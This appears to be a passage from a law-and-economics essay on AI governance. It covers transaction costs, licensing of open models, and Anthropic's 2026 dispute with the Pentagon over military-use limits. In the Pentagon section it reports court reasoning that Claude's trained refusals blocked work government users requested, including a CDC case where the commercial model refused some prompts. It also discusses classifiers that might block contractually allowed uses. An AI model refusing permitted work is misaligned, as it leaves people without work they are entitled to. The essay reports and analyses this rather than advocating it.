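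Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic". People have to discover whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check afterward that it is followed. They will trade a right only if the gain exceeds the total cost of these steps.

With many parties, a deal can fail even if negotiation is costless. Suppose each of five developers can pay 3 for a safety measure that is worth 1 to every developer, including itself. If all five pay, each gains 2. If one refuses while the other four pay, it gains 4 and the four still gain 1 each, so they do better by continuing than by abandoning the deal together. Each developer would therefore like to be the one that stays out. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model of companies that replace workers with AI and so shrink the market for each other's products. Even costless negotiation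 does not help there, because each company does best by automating, regardless of what the others do.

### Counting agreements

Suppose five developers sell to the same 2,000 businesses. If every developer negotiates safety conditions with every business, they need 10,000 agreements. If each developer writes a standard form, five documents are enough, although the businesses still have to accept them 10,000 times in total. If a legislature writes the conditions, one document applies to everyone without anyone having to accept it.

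If users of each of the five models could depict any of ten million people, getting everyone's consent in advance would take 50 million agreements. At five minutes each, those would take people more than four million hours. Each agreement would settle only whether a developer may let its users depict that person at all. Someone who is happy to appear in a friend's birthday card but not in a nude picture would need more detailed terms, and perhaps separate terms for each user.

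| Approach | Documents to write | Agreements with businesses | Agreements with people who could be depicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated contracts | 10,000 for the businesses alone | 10,000, each after bargaining | 50 million |
| Standard forms | 5 for businesses, 5 for people depicted | 10,000, without bargaining | 50 million, without bargaining |
| A statute forbidding depiction without consent | 1 | None | Only for depictions that people want |

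The last row is so much shorter because a law forbidding sexual images without consent protects people who do not want to appear in them, even if they do nothing. If the law allowed such images until someone objected, millions of people would have to object to each developer. Coase argued more generally that when bargaining is expensive, the choice of who starts with the right affects how well the economy works, because the parties may never correct a bad choice.

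### What a standard form leaves out

A standard form avoids the cost of bargaining because the developer writes the terms and the customer accepts them or goes elsewhere. Courts may not enforce every such form, but writing one costs far less than negotiating thousands of contracts.

Standard terms save on negotiation, but they also skip the bargaining through which Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser find out which uses are worthwhile. Suppose a developer's form forbids medical advice. An exception for a small clinic would be worth $15,000 more to the clinic than it would cost the developer, but negotiating it would cost the two sides $20,000, so the clinic goes without. A hospital chain with $2 million at stake would pay to negotiate one. Standard terms therefore tend to fit large customers better than small ones, because large customers can get them changed.

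Competition between developers gives customers some protection against bad terms. It protects strangers much less, because they don't choose the developer. A developer might even gain customers by loosening its rules on depicting real people.

### Shared clauses for open models

Developers who release models for anyone to download cannot bargain with each user, so they depend on standard licenses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, studied the spread of the licenses that Contractor and colleagues had proposed. In January 2024 they collected data on 174,163 licensed models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They also sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses by hand into 22 distinct restrictions, and interviewed four developers who had chosen such licenses.

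"Responsible AI" licenses, the most common type with limits on use, covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. Only the Apache license, an open-source license without such limits, covered more. Responsible AI licenses ranked fourth by downloads, so some of the most popular models were released without them.

Six of the seven licenses forbade harming minors, breaking the law and harassing people, but only three restricted medical advice. The overlap suggests that developers do not need to bargain much over basic prohibitions and a common text could cover most of them.

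Counting documents leaves out some costs that developers described in the interviews. One said the team lacked the expertise and resources to write a license. Another worried that people would struggle to tell one modified license from another. McDuff and colleagues therefore proposed "standardized customization", in which a developer starts with a fixed set of clauses and ticks boxes to add others, such as restrictions for medical models. Four interviews with people who had already adopted these licenses are weak evidence of what developers in general want, but the proposal makes sense as a way to reduce the work of both drafting and reading licenses.

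The group then built the tool. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers used it to create 308 licenses in 14 months, each with ten mandatory clauses and up to 15 optional ones. By then, the number of models with limits on use had risen from about 45,000 to roughly 79,000, but their share had fallen to 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models. Open-source licenses without such limits covered 61.5%.

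In a more recent count, Chae, Kim and colleagues (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026) examined only the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, and found an acceptable use policy for 21.2% of them. The 21.2% excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, because neither their model cards nor their licenses mention Alibaba's usage policy. Counting Qwen would nearly double the figure, but a policy that users are unlikely to see does little to limit them. The paper calls for a standard template, as McDuff and colleagues do.

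A template makes a condition easy to write, but someone still has to pass it on each time the model changes hands. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a model had a license written for machine learning, the application kept that type of license in only 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a license, but of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known license, 314 had dropped it. An earlier audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a rate of 0.4%.

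Both audits compared license labels. A programmer can put an open-source license on her own code and still give users the model's terms separately, so a changed label does not prove a breach. But with rates this low, it seems unlikely that most users of these applications see the original conditions.

### Merges's alternative to compulsory licenses

High transaction costs are the usual argument for a statutory license. Merges replied in *Contracting into liability rules* (1996) that rights holders often solve the problem themselves. "Repeat players", people and companies that need to trade rights repeatedly, have a reason to build institutions that make trading cheaper.

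Merges's examples include ASCAP and BMI, the American societies that license songs for public performance, and the patent pools that car and aircraft manufacturers set up to share inventions. If 1,000 songwriters each dealt with 1,000 radio stations, they would need a million agreements, compared with 2,000 if everyone dealt with one society. The society still charges set prices, much like a statutory license, but its members agreed to join and it can negotiate new prices as the market changes. Merges therefore opposed a proposed compulsory license for digital content used in multimedia products. He thought strong property rights would push the industry to build its own institutions, and he saw evidence that it was already doing so.

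Holland (2010), in *The Winding Stream*, tested the argument on internet radio. American law gives internet stations a statutory license to play recordings. Talks over the first rates began in November 1998, and hearings did not start until July 2001. Small stations objected to the result, and in 2002 Congress suspended the rates for them so they could negotiate. Officials set new rates in 2007, some stations challenged them in court, and Congress passed two more laws to make room for a settlement. The two sides finally agreed on rates for 2010 that were 51% of the official ones.

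This supports Merges's view that people in an industry price rights better than officials do, or at least more acceptably to both sides. It also supports critics such as Lemley (2012), whose *Contracting Around Liability Rules* argues that parties can bargain their way out of a bad statutory price just as they can out of a bad property rule. The internet stations did this, although Congress had to suspend the official rates first.

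Private societies also need oversight by officials, because a society that controls millions of songs can charge too much. *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* (2024) describes how ASCAP and BMI still operate under antitrust settlements that let federal courts set their rates.

Merges's argument fits the commercial side of AI fairly well. Developers and business customers deal with each other constantly, so they could agree to replace five forms with one standard use policy. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, expect societies like ASCAP to help authors and publishers license their work for AI. That also fits the argument, since publishers have works to license every year.

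A collecting society would be harder to organize for people at risk from misuse. A songwriter joins one because she expects royalties, which also pay for its staff. A woman whom a stranger might depict in a sexual image does not know whether it will happen, may face it only once, and has nothing she wants to sell. A society of ten million people like her would need only five agreements with developers, but it would still have to sign up every member and find someone to pay for the work. Actors and singers might manage this, because they license their faces and voices for a living.

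An industry society like ASCAP would not solve this problem. ASCAP's members lose money if it charges too little for their songs, but if developers and their customers agree on weak safety conditions, much of the loss falls on people who are not party to the agreement.

### AI agents as negotiators

AI agents might make it affordable for ten million people to each reach an agreement with five developers, which would take 50 million agreements. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. A delivery truck's agent could offer to pay the residents of a street for the truck's fumes or choose another route, and the agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could form a coalition instantly. At one cent per agreement, the 50 million agreements would cost $500,000.

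Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, also expect agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting much cheaper, but they warn that markets full of agents can still produce poor results when deals affect outsiders or one side knows more than the other. Both problems arise with sexual deepfakes. A man who wants to make one in secret will not send an agent to ask permission, and the woman's agent cannot bargain with someone it does not know about. Agents would help far more with uses that people are willing to discuss openly, such as licensing a voice for an advertisement.

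### The cost of public rules

Counting a public rule as one statute understates its cost, because companies lobby over the draft, agencies inspect, and people go to court over what the words mean. Coase wrote that the government's administrative machine "is not itself costless" and that general rules will sometimes apply where they make no sense. He also noted that doing nothing is an option. If a rule costs more than the harm it prevents, people are better off living with the harm.

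The count also assumes one jurisdiction. A developer can use nearly the same contract form everywhere, but if it sells in 30 countries, it may have to follow 30 laws. Chae and colleagues note that EU disclosure duties for advanced models apply above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, while California's apply above 10<sup>26</sup>. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be above the EU threshold but below California's. Its developer needs lawyers to work that out, and to check again whenever either legislature changes its threshold.

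### Ranking the three instruments

The ranking depends on who needs protection, as some invented but plausible prices show. Suppose a standard form costs $200,000 to write and each business spends $200 reading it. Each consent agreement with a person who could be depicted costs $5. Passing a statute and enforcing it for ten years costs $50 million. A statutory license costs another $20 million for setting prices, plus $5 for each notice and payment to a person depicted.

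| Instrument | Covering 2,000 business customers | Extra cost of covering ten million people |
|---|---|---|
| Private license terms | $3 million | $250 million |
| Direct regulation | $50 million | Included |
| Statutory license | $70 million | $50 million, if each person receives one notice |

Private license terms are by far the cheapest option for conditions that concern only developers and their customers, followed by direct regulation and then a statutory license. When the conditions must also protect ten million strangers, direct regulation is cheapest at $50 million, followed by a statutory license at $120 million and private terms at $253 million. Different prices would change the totals, and the table leaves out the cost of enforcing private terms, which would make them more expensive. If AI agents cut the cost of a consent agreement to a cent, private terms would become the cheapest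 for both groups, but only for uses whose makers ask for consent first.

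## Holdout and bargaining power: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on two limits on the military's use of Claude, though they had no trouble finding each other or negotiating. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations, which is close to what economists call a holdout.

### Three kinds of refusal

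Suppose a railway needs ten adjoining plots of land. Each is worth $100,000 to its owner, and the complete strip is worth $1.5 million to the railway, so a sale could make everyone better off. The railway buys nine plots for $110,000 each. Without the tenth, it could resell them for only about $900,000, so it would now pay the last owner up to $600,000. If she gets that much, the railway will have spent $1.59 million on a strip worth $1.5 million. If all ten owners see the advantage of selling last, each will wait for the others to sell.

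The last owner is a holdout. The railway needs her consent, and she withholds it to get a larger share of the gain. If the railway could go around her plot for an extra $130,000, she could not get more than that.

A bilateral monopoly needs only two parties. Suppose one factory makes a part that fits only one airline's planes. The part costs 40 to make and is worth 100 to the airline. Both would gain from any price between 40 and 100, but neither has anyone else to deal with, and they may argue over the price for so long that the planes are grounded.

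An owner may also refuse on principle, perhaps because her parents are buried on the land. A higher price would not change her mind, but the railway could still go around her land.

### From agreement to ultimatum

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for military customers. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

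These two limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it worried that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

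On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the request into a general policy by ordering the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman (2026), an expert on government procurement law, reports in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Hegseth gave the department 180 days to do this. He also told it to use models whose usage policies would not limit lawful military applications.

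Relations had already worsened over the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a contractor whose software includes Claude, about Claude's use in the operation. Pentagon officials took this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere with a mission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them the company had no objection to the use.

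Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

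Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work that had nothing to do with the military. He made formal determinations under two statutes on March 3.

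Under Secretary Emil Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo that called Anthropic a "hostile party". On the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's deal and its amendment

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It allowed any lawful use and dealt with autonomous weapons and surveillance by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

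Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. By March 2 OpenAI had amended its terms. Under the new wording, the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

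### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because Congress sends challenges under the two statutes to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
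| Court | U.S. District Court in San Francisco | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside on August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld on September 25, 2026, by 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government, denied it a hearing beforehand, and exceeded their powers under section 3252. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the government could not show how, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining justification was a loss of trust, which officials blamed partly on the company's statements to the press. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

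She did not dispute the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers. In an earlier order in March, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude".

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work government users had asked for. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority therefore thought the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk.

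Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch", but Katsas replied that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The law also requires officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to examining every contractor's use of Claude.

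On free speech, the majority looked at the timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon expanded its business with the company, and officials acted only when the negotiations failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its limits, and in her view Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that officials dislike. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not need to consider free speech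 because she decided the case on the statute.

The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older law is limited to an "adversary". This shows that the risk need not come from an enemy, but not what "manipulate" means. Henderson's reading better explains why Congress put "manipulate" at the end of a list of hostile acts. The majority's reading also covers almost every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests, and it leaves the Secretary's own judgment about necessity as the main limit on the power. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

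The facts about Claude's refusals were also weaker than the majority's summary suggests. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States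 Department of War*. In the meantime the designation under the 2018 law stands.

### Whether Anthropic was a holdout

Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors is good evidence that Anthropic was not a holdout. Unlike the railway, which needed all ten plots, the Pentagon needed one willing supplier. Other model makers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), and OpenAI announced its deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

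Anthropic did not behave like a holdout either. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that it asked for more money, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which someone holding out for a higher price would not do. The two limits had been in the military terms from the start, and Anthropic kept them when keeping them became expensive. It told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement.

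Anthropic seems to have refused on principle, but not purely so. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons rested partly on what Claude could do reliably at the time, so a more reliable model might have resolved it. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. If he described the offer correctly, the company was willing to compromise, but it wanted control over the exceptions rather than payment for them. The offer is also the closest thing in the record to the operational veto that Hegseth complained about. An officer who had to call a supplier for permission during a mission could reasonably object, even if the supplier always agreed.

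For a few months the relationship resembled a bilateral monopoly. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks, and Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude to propose targets in the war with Iran, according to press reports that Tillipman cites. Commanders reportedly depended on Claude so heavily that the administration was ready to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

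The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some leverage, but not much that it could use. Suppose replacing Claude would have cost the Pentagon $300 million overnight, or $50 million over six months. Anthropic could then have demanded up to $300 million to stay, but only if it could leave overnight. In fact, it could not switch off the models it had already delivered, it was offering an orderly handover, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

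The government had more bargaining power. When an ordinary buyer and seller fail to agree, each usually goes back to its other options, but Hegseth could make Anthropic's other options worse. Suppose a contract would earn a developer $100 million in profit, but accepting a clause it dislikes would cost it $150 million in lost staff and customers. It should turn the contract down. If refusing would also cost it $1 billion in business with other companies, it should sign and accept the $50 million net loss. That is why Hegseth's order to contractors mattered much more than the loss of the contract. Lin blocked the order, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling still lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them.

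### How competition weakens safety terms

When there are several suppliers, the danger is the opposite of holdout, because the customer can buy from whichever developer sets the loosest safety conditions.

Suppose three developers could supply the Pentagon, and the work would yield a total profit of 60. Each developer also values a ban on autonomous weapons at 30, if the ban holds. If all three insist on the ban, the Pentagon accepts it and splits the work among them. If any developers drop the demand, they share the work, the others get nothing, and the ban fails.

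| What the other two developers do | Developer's gain if it keeps the ban | Developer's gain if it drops the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 50 | 60 |
| One keeps it and one drops it | 0 | 30 |
| Both drop it | 0 | 20 |

Each developer does better by dropping the ban whatever the others do, so all three drop it and gain 20 each. They would have had 50 each if they had all refused. An agreement to refuse together might solve this, but it could conflict with competition law. If one developer refuses on principle, as Anthropic did, it loses its share of the work and the ban still fails.

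Altman expected something like this. He told employees that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

The example leaves out employees and the public, who moved OpenAI's terms in the other direction within days. Their pressure depended on publicity, though. OpenAI published only some of its wording, and most people will never hear about the terms of an ordinary defense contract. The amendment also left the government to decide what the applicable laws allow. In this case, competition probably did more to weaken the two limits than Anthropic's refusal did to protect them.

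### Should a vendor be able to refuse a lawful use?

The case against Anthropic has four steps:

1. Officials who answer to voters should decide which lawful military operations to carry out.
2. A contract that forbids a lawful use gives part of that decision to a company.
3. The military cannot always replace the company in time, so it may have to live with the company's decision.
4. The Pentagon should therefore refuse such contracts.

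Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, said in an AFPI statement that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." Katsas had a similar concern, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

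Few people would reject the first step. The second is weaker than it looks, because officials can buy from someone else and they agreed to Anthropic's limits in the first place. The argument depends most on the third. It is plausible for a system in use during a war, and a trained refusal could cause trouble even if the developer never touches the model again, but it is mainly a reason to have a second supplier ready. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that the Pentagon should not sign. They do not justify penalizing a company for declining, the part of the dispute that Lin and Henderson objected to.

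The case for Anthropic's limits starts from gaps in the law:

1. Some uses of AI could do serious harm and still be lawful, or at least lawful as the government reads the law.
2. The people harmed often cannot stop these uses, since someone under secret surveillance may never find out.
3. Congress has not closed the gaps.
4. A developer can refuse to supply its model for such uses.
5. Until the law catches up, developers should therefore be free to insist on limits.

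Amodei's example was surveillance. Agencies may be able to lawfully collect many scattered pieces of information about an American, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of that person's life at a scale that was never practical before. As defenders of the Pentagon can point out, a contract is rarely the only check, because the Constitution and surveillance statutes still apply. But those laws are little help if the worry is that they permit too much.

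The fourth step of the argument is weak. Anthropic could refuse, but it could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have had trouble noticing a breach. The Pentagon could also go to OpenAI. A company's conscience is an unreliable safeguard too, because another developer might accept mass surveillance or refuse uses that most voters want.

The number of suppliers matters to both arguments. If the Pentagon can choose among several good models, one developer's refusal is neither much of a veto nor much of a check on the government. If only one model will do, the refusal is both, and the objection that nobody elected the company is strongest. Contracts are therefore a poor long-term answer for both sides.

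### Tillipman's critique of regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract". She argues that agreements between the Pentagon and individual companies now contain rules on surveillance, targeting and autonomous weapons that should come from public law. Nobody debates these agreements in public, and a new negotiation or a new supplier can undo them. Her best example is OpenAI's amendment, in which the company's chief executive revised terms on military surveillance in a few days, partly through posts on social media.

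Much of her criticism concerns who decides what "lawful" means. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's agreement addresses similar concerns by referring to existing laws and policies, which the Pentagon interprets and applies. Two contracts can therefore seem to forbid the same thing but let different parties decide what counts as a violation. OpenAI says that its agreement refers to the laws "as they exist today", but the public has not seen the full text, and the interpretation of a law can change even if its wording is fixed.

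The word "intentionally" raises a similar problem. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map the contacts of a foreign suspect, and the result includes a detailed profile of the suspect's American cousin. The analyst did not set out to watch the cousin, so the Pentagon could say that nobody had intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman suggests defining surveillance to include foreseeable results like this one, or adding procedures that apply whenever such results occur.

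Even a clear prohibition may not help in time. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that objects to the government's conduct usually has to keep performing and seek a remedy, typically money, months or years later. Tillipman thinks many of these AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the main procurement rules. The usual disputes process does not apply to these agreements unless the parties write it in. A developer might be able to terminate the agreement, but that means withdrawing the whole model after the contested use has happened, and the reported plan to keep Claude by force suggests that the government might not allow the withdrawal.

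Technical safeguards can act sooner. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon only through the cloud, controls access, and uses classifiers to check that nobody crosses its limits. Tillipman considers this potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal, but she asks what happens if a classifier blocks a use that the contract allows. Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would object, and Altman has said the safeguards may annoy the government.

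She argues that Congress and the courts should settle these questions. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, issued after she wrote in March, has strengthened her case, because a developer now has to consider that insisting on a limit could lead to its exclusion. But statutes share one of the weaknesses she describes, because executive officials interpret them too, often in secret. A law on military AI would therefore need clear definitions and someone outside the Pentagon with the power to check how officials apply them.

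### The same dispute under each instrument

| | Who sets the limits | Do they cover rival suppliers? | What happens to a developer that objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private license terms | Developer and Pentagon together | No | It can refuse, and may lose the customer |
| Statutory license | Legislature | Only for use under the license | It gets paid but cannot refuse |
| Direct regulation | Legislature or agency | Yes | It can still refuse, unless the law says otherwise |

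The two limits on the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's AI were private license terms, so they applied only as long as the Pentagon was willing to accept them. Anthropic kept its principles when the Pentagon changed its mind, but the limits did not carry over when the work moved to OpenAI.

Under a statutory license, the Pentagon could have used Claude at a set price, roughly as it could have if the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act had been carried out. There would have been no ultimatum and no blacklisting, but payment would not have resolved Anthropic's objection. Congress could have written the two limits into the license, which would have bound the Pentagon when it used a model without the developer's consent. But a statutory license does not stop willing parties from making their own deal, so the Pentagon could have avoided the limits by signing with OpenAI.

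A statute restricting mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would have covered Claude, OpenAI's models and anything the Pentagon built itself, so neither Anthropic's refusal nor OpenAI's acceptance would have mattered much. The statute would also have answered the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives, because elected legislators would have set the limits. Congress might have set limits Anthropic disliked, or allowed both uses outright. Anthropic could still have declined to take part, as long as the law left it free to do so.

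Public rules can also remove safety conditions. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, has drafted a procurement rule that would require contractors to allow their AI systems to be used for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also bar those systems from refusing to produce an output because of the contractor's own discretionary policies. If the rule were adopted, a developer with Anthropic's two objections could avoid it only by giving up the contracts it covers.

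## Information asymmetry: who knows how risky a use is

Anthropic and the Pentagon each knew something the other did not. Anthropic understood how reliable Claude was, and the Pentagon knew what it wanted Claude to do. The same thing happens in ordinary business. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read chest scans. The developer knows it tested the model almost entirely on adults, and the hospital knows half its patients are children. The use is dangerous, but neither side can see this until one tells the other what it knows.

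A developer knows its model better than its customers and regulators do, and far better than the people a use might harm. But often only the user knows what the model is being used for. Economists call these gaps information asymmetries, and each of the four causes different problems.

### Customers and the market for lemons

When buyers cannot judge quality, a market can fail for everyone in it. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know whether their cars are bad ones, or lemons, but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that offer too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale is then worse, so offers fall again, and in the extreme case trade stops.

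Suppose a hospital chain would pay $100,000 a year for a careful developer's model and $60,000 for a careless developer's. Supplying the model costs the careful developer $85,000, including testing and monitoring, and the careless one $50,000. If half of all developers are careful and the chain cannot tell which, it will pay the average, $80,000. The careful developer loses $5,000 a year on every such customer, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Once only careless developers remain, the price falls to $60,000. The chain and its developer then gain $10,000 a year between them, instead of the $15,000 they would have gained from the careful product.

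Unlike the owner of a used car, a developer can also lower quality after building a good reputation. Even if three-quarters of developers were careful and the price were $90,000, any careful developer could save $35,000 by quietly cutting its safety work, and customers would keep paying the same price.

Publishing safety terms does not show customers which developers are careful, because a careless developer can copy a careful one's acceptable use policy in an afternoon. A promise helps customers tell them apart only if it would cost a careless developer more to keep than a careful one. Guarantees, which were among Akerlof's examples, can meet this condition, because a developer that promised to pay for its model's errors would lose a lot of money if the model were often wrong.

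*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood on November 6, 2025. Two people checked each service's documents against 59 questions. None of the six companies gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability, and all made users responsible for the outputs. The terms listed forbidden uses but not suitable ones, so a reader would not learn from them if a developer had tested its model only on adults. The study left out business contracts, in which a large customer may be able to negotiate a warranty.

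Few people would notice a better promise anyway. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that only 8% of people who use social media and video platforms say they read the terms thoroughly before agreeing. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused*, Soneji, Panda and colleagues (2025) showed people short summaries of clauses from website policies. Most said they understood the clauses, but they saw a bias toward the company in about two-thirds of cases. These results are preliminary, and people may believe they understand a clause when they don't.

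Getting people to read the rules may not change what they do, either. Ofcom's *T&Cs on screen* describes an experiment on a simulated social media platform in which prompting people as they scrolled was the only effective way to get them to open the rules. But 19% to 23% of people in each of the five groups reported a post that broke the rules, with no significant difference between groups. Reporting was a secondary measure, so this is only modest evidence that knowing a safety condition has little effect on behavior.

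A more optimistic theory holds that careful developers will prove they are careful. The most careful one publishes its test results, the next most careful follows so that customers don't group it with the rest, and eventually customers infer that developers who publish nothing are careless. This requires proof that is cheap to provide and hard to fake.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the sources of training data and the methods of safety tests. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies. The index measures openness, not safety. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these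 five companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which fits Akerlof's argument, since business customers can ask questions and take a large contract elsewhere. But no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so even business customers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects skill or memorized answers.

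A statutory license could make this worse. If the official rate were $80,000, the careful developer would lose $5,000 on every customer and could not turn any of them away. Regulation does better, because a minimum standard can force careless developers to improve or leave, and hospitals would then pay $100,000 with confidence. However, if customers can see only that a model passed, a developer earns nothing extra for doing more than the minimum. Officials must also be able to tell careful work from careless work.

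### Regulators and the Medicare breach

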